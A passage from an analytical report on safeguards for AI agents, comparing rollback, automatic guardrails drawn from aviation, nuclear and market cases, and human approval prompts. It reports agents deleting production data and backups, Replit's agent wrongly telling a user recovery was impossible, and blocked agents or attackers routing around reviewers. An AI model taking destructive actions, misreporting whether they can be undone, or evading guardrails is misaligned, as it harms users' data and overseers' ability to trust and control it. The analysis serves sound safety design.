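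The same figures show when requiring approval is worthwhile. Suppose one action in 1,000 is bad and each approval takes a minute of an engineer's time, worth $1. If every bad action were reversible, the expected loss without approval would be 50 cents per action, so even a perfect approver would cost more than she saved. If 1% of bad actions were irreversible, the expected loss would be about $10.50 per action, and an approver who caught only one bad action in ten would save more than she cost. Dropping approval therefore makes sense for reversible actions, but only if someone can tell in advance which actions are reversible.

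People find it hard to judge whether a tool's effects can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents use, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, with AI suggestions for most of it. His ratings matched the original labels for 75 of 148 tools and were less optimistic about recovery for 67. They also replayed 1,209 harmless agent runs to see how often a policy based on their labels would have required approval. It would have done so 1,904 times, against 1,895 for a cruder rule that separated reading from writing. Saving copies of files beforehand removed only one of those requests. The tasks came from benchmarks and the agent ran on an older model, so it may be possible to reduce requests more in other workloads.

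Acting first also assumes that somebody notices the harm, that a good earlier state exists, that the reversal works, and that nothing has left the system. The assumptions depend on each other. Suppose a service keeps deleted data for 48 hours. If an agent deletes a database at six on Friday evening and staff discover it at nine on Monday morning, 63 hours have passed and the data is gone. In this case, slow detection raises *q* as well as *T*. Slow detection can also make backups useless. If an agent corrupts a few records a day, every backup the company still has may contain errors by the time anyone notices.

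### Knight Capital: an earlier state that was not safe

Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Its order router, the program that sent customers' orders to the exchanges, turned 212 orders into more than 4 million trades. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

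Knight had written new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was starting that day. Orders for the programme carried a flag that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. When flagged orders reached that server, they activated Power Peg. It kept sending orders because in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and had not retested Power Peg afterwards.

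Engineers searching for the fault then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Flagged orders kept arriving and now activated the old code, Power Peg, on those servers too. Power Peg had done no harm for years because no orders triggered it. Knight went back to the old code while the new orders continued, so it restored only half of the earlier state and made the problem worse.

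Other protections failed as well. Knight had installed the new code in stages over several days, but the exchange's programme began only on 1 August, so the early stages could not have tested the code on the programme's real orders. From about 8 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Even a correct rollback would have stopped only new orders, because it could not have cancelled the trades Knight had already made with other firms.

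### CrowdStrike: a reversal that could not reach the machines

The security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and reversed it at 05:27, only 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In that time the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, by Microsoft's count in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, and disrupted hospitals and airlines.

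The reversal protected machines that had not yet received the update. Many others were stuck in a loop of crashing and restarting, and could not stay online long enough to download the correction. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave workaround steps that staff had to carry out on the affected machines. About 99% of the company's Windows sensors were online again by the evening of 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). That was ten days after the faulty update, which CrowdStrike had withdrawn in little more than an hour. The formula above counts harm only until detection, so it understates losses like these, which continued until someone repaired each machine.

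A canary release would probably have limited the damage. CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. It skipped these stages for this kind of update because such updates respond to new threats, and relied instead on an automatic validation check, which had a bug. If the first stage had covered 1% of the affected machines and the company had stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company would also have needed to treat a machine's silence as a warning, since a crashed machine may not be able to report the crash. CrowdStrike later promised canary releases for these updates.

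### Replit: a recovery the agent called impossible

Jason Lemkin suffered a smaller loss in July 2025, when Replit's agent wiped his records on executives and more than 1,190 companies. When he asked whether he could restore them, the agent told him that rollback would not work. In a post dated 18 July and reprinted by LatestLY, he wrote that the agent had claimed it had destroyed every version of the database, but "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." He recovered the data. Fortune reported that he suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options existed.

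The agent could have misled him in either direction. A user who wrongly believes data is gone may rebuild the system over copies he could still have restored, while one who wrongly believes a restore is available may let an agent take a risk he would otherwise have refused. The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback as covering "any database changes", so the correct answer was available. An agent's statement about whether its own action is reversible should carry little weight until someone has checked the backup or tried the restore on a copy.

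### When the backups go too

In February 2026, an agent destroyed DataTalks.Club's data along with the backups. The owner, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code to move a website with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the tool unable to distinguish real systems from those it could safely delete. It removed the live network, services and database.

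In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev, posting as alexeyondata, wrote that the deleted database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, and that all the automated snapshots were deleted too. To get faster help from Amazon Web Services, which restored the data, he moved to a support plan that added 10% to his bill. His own rollback had failed completely, and he depended on a copy he did not control.

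PocketOS turned out to be a similar case. Its founder, Jer Crane, had reported that the deletion also removed the backups. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account that the backups only looked unavailable and that the company keeps separate off-site "disaster backups" for every customer. Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. Before the recovery, PocketOS had been rebuilding what it could by hand.

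Railway already had a safeguard that would have made this unnecessary. A customer who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion sent by a program took effect immediately. Eleven days before the PocketOS accident, another customer had lost a database to a deletion sent by a program, and a Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the deletion was permanent. After PocketOS, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions sent by programs.

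The new delay covers only one kind of deletion. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad), a customer who had read about the PocketOS recovery asked for the same help after a command inside the database destroyed its contents. The reply on Railway's forum was that the storage volume was intact, so the company had no snapshot to offer. The business records disappear in both kinds of accident, but whether a company can recover them after an agent's mistake may depend on which command the agent used.

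### Harms with no earlier state to return to

A backup restores data to its owner but does not remove copies that other people hold. Waghmare and Sufi therefore class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. If a company's agent leaks a password, the company can make it useless by replacing it. But this does not retrieve customer records that somebody has already used the password to download, and a patient's medical history cannot be replaced as a password can.

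A rollback can also leave trust damaged. Lemkin recovered his data, but he had asked publicly how anyone could "use it in production if it ignores all orders". Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones and improving its rollback. Those changes give customers a reason to trust the product again, but some will have left before they see evidence that the changes work.

Compensation for injury or death differs from a refund, which leaves the customer in a state she accepts as equivalent to the one she started in. Money can pay for an injured person's treatment and lost earnings, but it may not restore the use of a hand, and it cannot bring a dead person back to life. A hospital that discovers its software has ordered ten times the correct dose can fix the software for the next patient, but the first has already received the drug.

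The formula can still include such harms, because *H* can be any number. If a company values a death at $10 million and expects one in every million bad actions, the death adds $10 to the expected loss per bad action, far less than the $300 cost of an ordinary reversal. On those figures, the company would do better to spend money on making restores cheaper than on preventing the death. People have to decide whether to count a death that way before they choose *H*.

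## Automatic protection in aircraft, reactors and markets

Because nobody can restore a crashed aircraft or a melted reactor core from a backup, engineers in aviation and nuclear power have spent decades building machines that act before their operators do, or override them. American stock exchanges adopted automatic trading halts after the crash of 1987. Some of these systems have saved lives that no person could have saved, but one of them caused two aircraft crashes.

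### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) stops F-16 fighters from flying into the ground. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity (5g), and then returns control to the pilot. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8g. His jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor, in another aircraft, shouted at him over the radio to recover. A warning could not have saved the unconscious student, but the system pulled the jet up when he was less than four seconds from impact.

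The designers of the Air Force's ground collision avoidance system ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and avoid the ground. Avoiding the ground comes last because pilots can switch the system off, and they would soon do so if it kept interrupting them. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the absence of false alarms did the most to win their trust. To decide when the system should act, engineers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they were no longer comfortable continuing. The system acts within the "nuisance budget", the short interval between that moment and the last moment at which a maximum climb would still clear the ground. An alert pilot will normally have pulled up by then.

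The head of Lockheed Martin Israel has credited the system, which Lockheed Martin helped develop, with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. That count may be out of date, because Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page gives the same figures and still describes installations due in 2019 and 2020 as future plans. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force's research laboratory (AFRL), gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, an estimate based on analysis of past accidents rather than performance in service.

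Pilots can switch the system off beforehand or override it during a manoeuvre. Operational pilots have mostly let it operate, and *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) found after a year that they generally trusted it to an appropriate degree. More false alarms might have reduced that trust. In *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation*, F-16 pilots in a simulator trusted a missile warning sensor less as its false alarms increased, and chose to give it a smaller role. Lyons and colleagues also warn against too much trust, because pilots who expect a rescue may fly more aggressively.

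Auto GCAS also needs working equipment. In January 2026, Taiwan lost an F-16V that did not have the system. A former instructor told NOWnews, in *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), that people should not assume it would have prevented the crash. Auto GCAS takes its data from the mission computer, so if that computer had failed, Auto GCAS would have failed too.

### Überlingen: two sets of instructions

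Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which gives orders but leaves the pilots to carry them out. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates when each will come closest. Above 20,000 feet, it warns the crew about 48 seconds before that point and orders them to climb or descend at 35 seconds. If both aircraft have the system, their computers coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

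On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. According to the timeline in the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a controller in Zurich told the Tupolev crew to descend at 21:34:49. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, told them to climb and told the Boeing crew to descend. The Boeing crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's commander followed the controller, although a copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS orders, near the town of Überlingen, and all 71 people aboard died.

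The German investigators' findings are more complicated than the lesson people often draw from the accident, that pilots should obey the machine. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The aircraft would also have separated if both crews had followed TCAS, because one would have climbed and the other descended. Instead, one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

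The controller did not know about the TCAS orders because no automatic link sent them to the ground. He was working alone at two workstations, with his telephone system and visual collision alert out of service, and he missed the Boeing crew's report that they were descending. TCAS could reverse its orders if a crew did the opposite, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two aircraft descended almost level with each other, so TCAS did not reverse its orders.

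The crews had also learned different rules. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, but a different passage prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS order. The Boeing's operator trained its pilots using clearer American guidance. The BFU accepted that pilots should in principle have the final decision, but reasoned that at this stage they have no better basis for making it than TCAS.

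Regulators had warnings of this problem before the Überlingen collision. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) recounts how a trainee controller contradicted TCAS over Japan in January 2001 and nearly caused a collision between two airliners carrying 677 people. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which EUROCONTROL was preparing when the Überlingen collision happened, describes another controller's instruction that was the opposite of the system's. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures to require pilots to follow a TCAS order even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

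### Three Mile Island: operators reduce the cooling

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but its fuel continued to produce heat. A relief valve that had opened to lower the pressure then failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

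About two minutes into the accident, the protection system detected low pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit and automatically started emergency pumps, which injected around 1,000 gallons of water a minute. According to the presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny, in *The Need for Change* (1979), an operator shut down one pump about two and a half minutes later and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

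He did this because the water level was rising in the pressuriser, a connected tank that controls the pressure, and operators had been trained never to let that tank fill completely. They relied on the pressuriser level because no instrument showed the water level in the reactor itself. In fact, water was boiling in the reactor and the steam was pushing water into the tank. A light on the control panel suggested that the relief valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes.

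The Kemeny Commission concluded that the Three Mile Island accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. Instead, about half the core melted, although little radiation escaped. The automatic system had far less information than the operators, but the one measurement it used, falling pressure, was the right one. The operators could override it at once, without having to show that the core was safe.

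After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission restricted operators' power to stop the pumps. It told operators of similar reactors to keep the pumps running, in most cases, until they had run for 20 minutes and the cooling water was at least 50°F below its boiling point. Operators could still stop the pumps, but only after checking a measurement that would have revealed the mistake at Three Mile Island.

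### The 737 MAX: one sensor against two pilots

The engines on Boeing's 737 MAX were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. MCAS used one of two sensors on the nose to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the reading was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

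On 29 October 2018 the sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain raised it with a switch on his control column. MCAS could reactivate five seconds after he released the switch. This cycle occurred more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failure set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

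Pilots could override MCAS with two switches that cut power to the motor moving the tail. A crew had done this on the same Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crews did not know it existed. The Ethiopian crew knew of it from warnings issued after the first crash, and they cut the power. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel that moves the tail by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

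Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and respond within about four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee found in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that one of the company's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. The people who were supposed to be the final safeguard therefore had to diagnose an unfamiliar system while it kept acting against them. (Pilots who seldom fly by hand may also lose some of the skill that such a recovery demands.)

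An early version of MCAS acted only when it detected both a high angle of attack and a high acceleration. When Boeing extended the system to low speeds, it dropped the acceleration requirement and allowed each activation to move the tail about four times as far. The corrected version compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and switches itself off if they disagree substantially. It acts only once for each high-angle event, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.

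### Reactors that give operators half an hour

At Three Mile Island the operators made the decisive mistake within five minutes. German reactor designers have long required automatic systems to handle the first 30 minutes of an accident without operator action, so that safety doesn't depend on such quick decisions. The EPR, a French and German design, also requires no action from the control room for 30 minutes. Operators use that time to work out what has happened, and take over when a choice needs judgement.

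Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor extends the period without human action to 72 hours for the accidents its designers planned for. Valves open automatically, and gravity carries water into the reactor from tanks above it. More water runs down the outside of the steel vessel around the reactor and carries away heat, so the design needs no pumps or outside electricity. After three days, people must refill the tanks.

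IEEE 603, a standard for reactor safety systems, also requires a protective action to run to completion once it has started. An operator must then take a separate, deliberate action to return the system to normal. These rules reduce the chance of a hasty interruption, but they protect only against the accidents that designers anticipated. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, a cooling system that needed no pumps started automatically on Unit 1 after the earthquake. Operators turned it off and on to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly, as their procedures required. It was off when the tsunami cut the power they needed to restart it.

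### Markets that stop trading

Stock-market circuit breakers halt trading automatically to give people time to think. In the United States, software compares the S&P 500 share index with the previous day's close. A fall of 7% halts trading in all shares for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% halts it again, but neither triggers a halt after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% stops trading for the rest of the day, and traders cannot override any of these halts.

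The 7% limit halted trading four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the COVID-19 pandemic.

| Date | Time of the halt (New York) | S&P 500 at the close, against the day before |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | At the opening, 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the market closed below the level that had triggered the halt. The halts may still have helped, since the news was getting worse and prices might have fallen further or faster without them. A working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without harming it. Some of its members run the mechanism they were assessing, and the group could not observe the same four days without halts.

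Research on other halts is less favourable. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, studied pauses in individual shares on the Nasdaq exchange. They found that pauses helped prices to reflect new information, but that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose afterwards.

A trading halt can also cause the fall it is meant to interrupt. Traders who expect the market to close may sell early to avoid being trapped, which economists call the *magnet effect*. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how a nearby limit can lower prices, increase volatility and make a halt more likely. China's experience in January 2016 is consistent with this. Its new rules halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market reached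 the first limit within minutes of opening and the second almost as soon as trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rules after four trading days.

The evidence therefore better supports halts as a way to give people time than as a way to calm them. The wide gap between the American limits also matters, because traders who return after a 7% fall are still far from the next halt.

### What separates the successes from MCAS

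The comparison of guardrails and reviewers gives a way to explain these results. In the same symbols, automatic protection is worth having if

*p*(1 − *m*)*H* > (1 − *p*)*fD*

Four conditions make this likely. If instruments can measure the danger, the miss rate *m* is low. If the system moves to a state known to be safe, the harm from a false alarm, *D*, is low. Independent sensors prevent one fault from triggering the system, which lowers the false alarm rate *f*. The fourth condition, few false alarms, depends partly on the third and partly on where engineers set the limit.

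| System | What it measures | State it moves to | Evidence it needs | Result of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Predicted path against the terrain | A climb, then the pilot's control | Position, altitude and map data | A short, unwanted climb |
| TCAS | Time until aircraft are closest | Separation in height | Signals from both aircraft | A brief change of altitude |
| Emergency cooling | Pressure in the cooling circuit | A core covered with water | Several pressure channels | Unneeded water in the circuit |
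| MCAS, first version | Angle of the wing to the air | A lower nose | One sensor | Possible loss of the aircraft |
| US circuit breaker | Fall in 500 share prices | A closed market | Prices of many shares | 15 minutes without trading |

MCAS had no safe state to move to when its reading was wrong, because lowering the nose of a level aircraft sends it towards the ground. The harm from a false activation, *D*, was therefore about as large as the harm from a miss, *H*. The two cancel, leaving the condition *p*(1 − *m*) > (1 − *p*)*f*, which means true activations would have had to outnumber false ones. MCAS was unlikely to meet that condition because it relied on a single exposed sensor and could repeat its action indefinitely. Auto GCAS could meet the original condition even if false activations were more common than true ones, since an unwanted climb usually wastes only a few seconds.

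How much a second sensor helps depends on whether it fails independently of the first. Suppose each sensor gives a falsely high reading on one flight in 10,000. If both must agree and they fail independently, a false activation happens on one flight in 100 million. But if 5% of the failures affect both sensors at once, perhaps because mechanics calibrated them with the same faulty tool, false activations happen on about one flight in 200,000. Requiring agreement also lets one sensor that fails to register danger block the protection. Reactor designers often use four channels and have the system activate when any two agree, so no single faulty channel can trigger or block it.

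The cases also suggest that an override is most useful when the person has information that the machine lacks and can use it before the harm occurs. Pilots are rarely in that position in the last 35 seconds before a mid-air collision. The Tupolev's commander and the operators at Three Mile Island overrode automatic systems that had better evidence than they did. The 737 MAX pilots had better evidence than MCAS, since they could see from other instruments that the nose was not too high, but they had neither a clear explanation nor enough time.

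### Which conditions hold for AI agents

Some dangers from AI agents are as measurable as falling pressure. Software can check the amount of a payment, the number of records a command will delete, or whether a token grants access outside the test environment. But it cannot measure whether a request to "clean up the old jobs" covers a colleague's job. In a stress test built on such ambiguous requests, Claude Code's auto mode let most of the unsafe actions through.

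Agents do better on the second condition. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, but an agent about to delete a database can usually stop and leave the data intact, so most false alarms do little harm. This advantage disappears if the agent is halfway through moving data between systems, or controls equipment that needs continuous adjustment. Knight Capital's engineers found that even returning to old software can be dangerous while new orders are still arriving. Some decisions have no safe default, such as whether to treat a missile warning as real, which the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983.

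Independent evidence is harder to obtain. A reviewer built from the same model as the agent and given the same instructions can share the agent's errors, just as two sensors calibrated with the same tool can share an error. A storage service that checks a token's permissions provides more independent protection because it doesn't depend on either model's interpretation. The corrected MCAS switches itself off when its sensors disagree. This approach suits agents only if the agent itself stops, because if only the guardrail switched off, the agent would carry on without it.

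Many current reviewers raise too many false alarms to meet aviation's standards. In the example of 10,000 agent actions, about five of every six actions blocked by auto mode would be safe, a rate no pilot would tolerate from Auto GCAS. The standard for reviewing agents can be looser because an agent can easily try another route, provided that the blocks don't lead users to grant broad permissions that bypass the reviewer.

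Guardrails on agents also face a problem that ground-collision systems do not, because agents and attackers can adapt to them. A blocked agent may look for another way to do the same thing, and an attacker may design a request to get past the reviewer. Markets are the closer comparison, because traders change their behaviour when they know where the limit is. A test of past accidents, like the one behind Auto GCAS's 98%, would therefore overstate how well a guardrail will work against an agent or attacker that adapts to it.

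The case for automatic protection is thus strongest for agent actions with a measurable limit and a harmless default, such as deleting a live database, paying more than a fixed sum or sending data to an unapproved address. Where the right answer is less clear, engineers can borrow the reactor designers' method and make the system wait. For example, the 48-hour delay that Railway extended after the PocketOS accident gives customers time to notice a deletion and cancel it, so the software does not have to work out what they wanted.

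## Human approval before an action runs

The main reason to ask someone to approve an agent's actions before they run is that the person who typed a request like "clean up the old jobs" can usually tell whether it covers a colleague's job, while software cannot. Approval can also prevent an irreversible action, which rollback cannot repair. But Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of its permission prompts, and it suspects that many of them click by reflex.

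The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are safe. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of commands. The useful figure is how often people refuse dangerous commands, which several experiments measured in 2026.

### Four steps at every prompt

A user has to understand an action before deciding whether to approve it. If a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test and it requests permission to run "python3 setup.py", the command doesn't show what is in the script, so she would be authorising whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses this example in an analysis of 290 reports about agents and files. In 31 of the reports, the prompt gave the user too little information, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human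 Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line.

The person approving an action then has to predict its effect, which depends on the state of the system as well as the command. Deleting a folder is harmless if a copy exists elsewhere. One of the 18 practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had approved an action expecting one result, but the agent did something different.

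Third, she compares the effect with what she wanted. She can do this better than any classifier, but only if she got the first two steps right.

Finally, the person approving commands has to be willing to refuse. Approving takes one keystroke, while refusing delays the work and may require an explanation. Careful reading also takes time: if she spent 30 seconds on each prompt and one command in 1,000 were dangerous, she would read for more than eight hours for each dangerous command. One interviewee said that checking defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

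Many people therefore skip some of the steps. Salerno and colleagues also surveyed practitioners, and 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents were describing their own habits, so they probably overstated how careful they are.

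Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code are not necessarily more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, too close to count as a real difference. Later code review cannot catch every harmful action, because a command that sends a password to a stranger, for example, may leave no trace in the finished program.

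### One dangerous command each

Anthropic ran the largest of these experiments before making auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands did not run, even when testers approved them. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier.

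The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The rest of this table follows from Anthropic's figures for how often only one of the two caught the danger.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a human approver to auto mode would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too, so human approval added even less protection than the testers' low overall success rate suggests.

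People's refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic presents this decline as evidence of fatigue, which is probably right. But testers already missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session, so fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure.

### How far the result carries

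With 1,053 testers, the true rate for people like these is probably between 12% and 16%, so sampling error is not a serious concern. The study's source and setting raise larger doubts. Anthropic sells auto mode and published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers were also working on code that was not theirs, in an environment where a disaster would have had no consequences for them.

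Suppose reading each command takes 30 seconds and costs 50 cents, one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a careful reader catches half of the dangerous ones. Reading is then worth the cost if a dangerous command would do more than $1,000 of harm, as it would to most production databases. Employees guarding their own company's data therefore have more reason to read than testers who lose nothing, and might catch much more than 13.6% of dangerous commands.

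The announcement also does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Someone who refused one prompt in seven at random would have scored about as well. In ordinary use people refuse 3% of prompts, so the testers probably did better than chance, but by an unknown margin. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when the dangerous command appeared. If the timing was not random, some of the fall from 17% to 5% may have occurred because people who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

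In Anthropic's other comparison, which used flagged sessions from real work, serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was rated at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a production database, but the rate was higher in manually approved sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

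These users had real projects to lose, which answers one objection to the experiment. But they were not randomly assigned to a mode, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. Anthropic does not report how often sessions were flagged in each mode, so the overall rates of serious harm could be the same. For example, if the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 260 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, both modes would have caused serious harm in about six sessions per 10,000.

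Many of the manual sessions may not have been fully manual either. Many users write standing permissions, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, so some of the harmful actions may never have produced a prompt. The comparison therefore measures approval as people use it, including these shortcuts. That is the right measure for choosing a product's default setting, but it provides little evidence of what an attentive reviewer could achieve.

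### Why people miss rare dangers

Psychologists have studied a similar failure in people who search images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), who varied how often the images contained a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This *low-prevalence effect* has since appeared in searches of mammograms and baggage scans. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% among radiologists and 95% among baggage screeners. In the example of 10,000 agent actions, only 0.1% are dangerous, a tenth of the lowest rate Wolfe's team tested.

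People who seldom find anything may miss targets because they start to demand more evidence before reporting one, which Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) call a criterion shift in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute the misses to drifting attention instead, based on an experiment with 60 people. If they are right, shorter shifts should help more than warnings to be suspicious.

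Training does not remove the effect. Wolfe's team later tried seven changes, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to slow down. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal monetary rewards made people faster and more accurate at finding rare targets, although rarity still had the stronger influence. This suggests that the testers' lack of a stake accounts for some of their misses but not most of them. Because reading a one-line command differs from searching a crowded image, the comparison supports the general pattern but not any particular number.

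Automation bias is a second problem, because an agent's request for approval is also a recommendation to approve. In a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some people a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. Those people missed events that the aid did not report, and followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. People without the aid did better at monitoring.

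Programmers similarly defer to agents and automated tests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the tests did not detect. The programmers knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, which suggests that a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the review worked.

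A visible failure made the programmers more alert, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the task right after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those decisions were right, since alerts often warn about interactions that do not matter for the patient. But a doctor who has correctly dismissed 50 alerts may dismiss an important one out of habit, because it looks the same as the others.

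Something similar seems to happen to people who review agents' code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience with agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. Their approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so they had not become more lenient in general. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found that approvals rose with a reviewer's experience but hardly at all with the calendar date. This is evidence against the other possible explanation, that the agents improved, because newer agents should have raised approvals for all reviewers.

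### When more questions let more danger through

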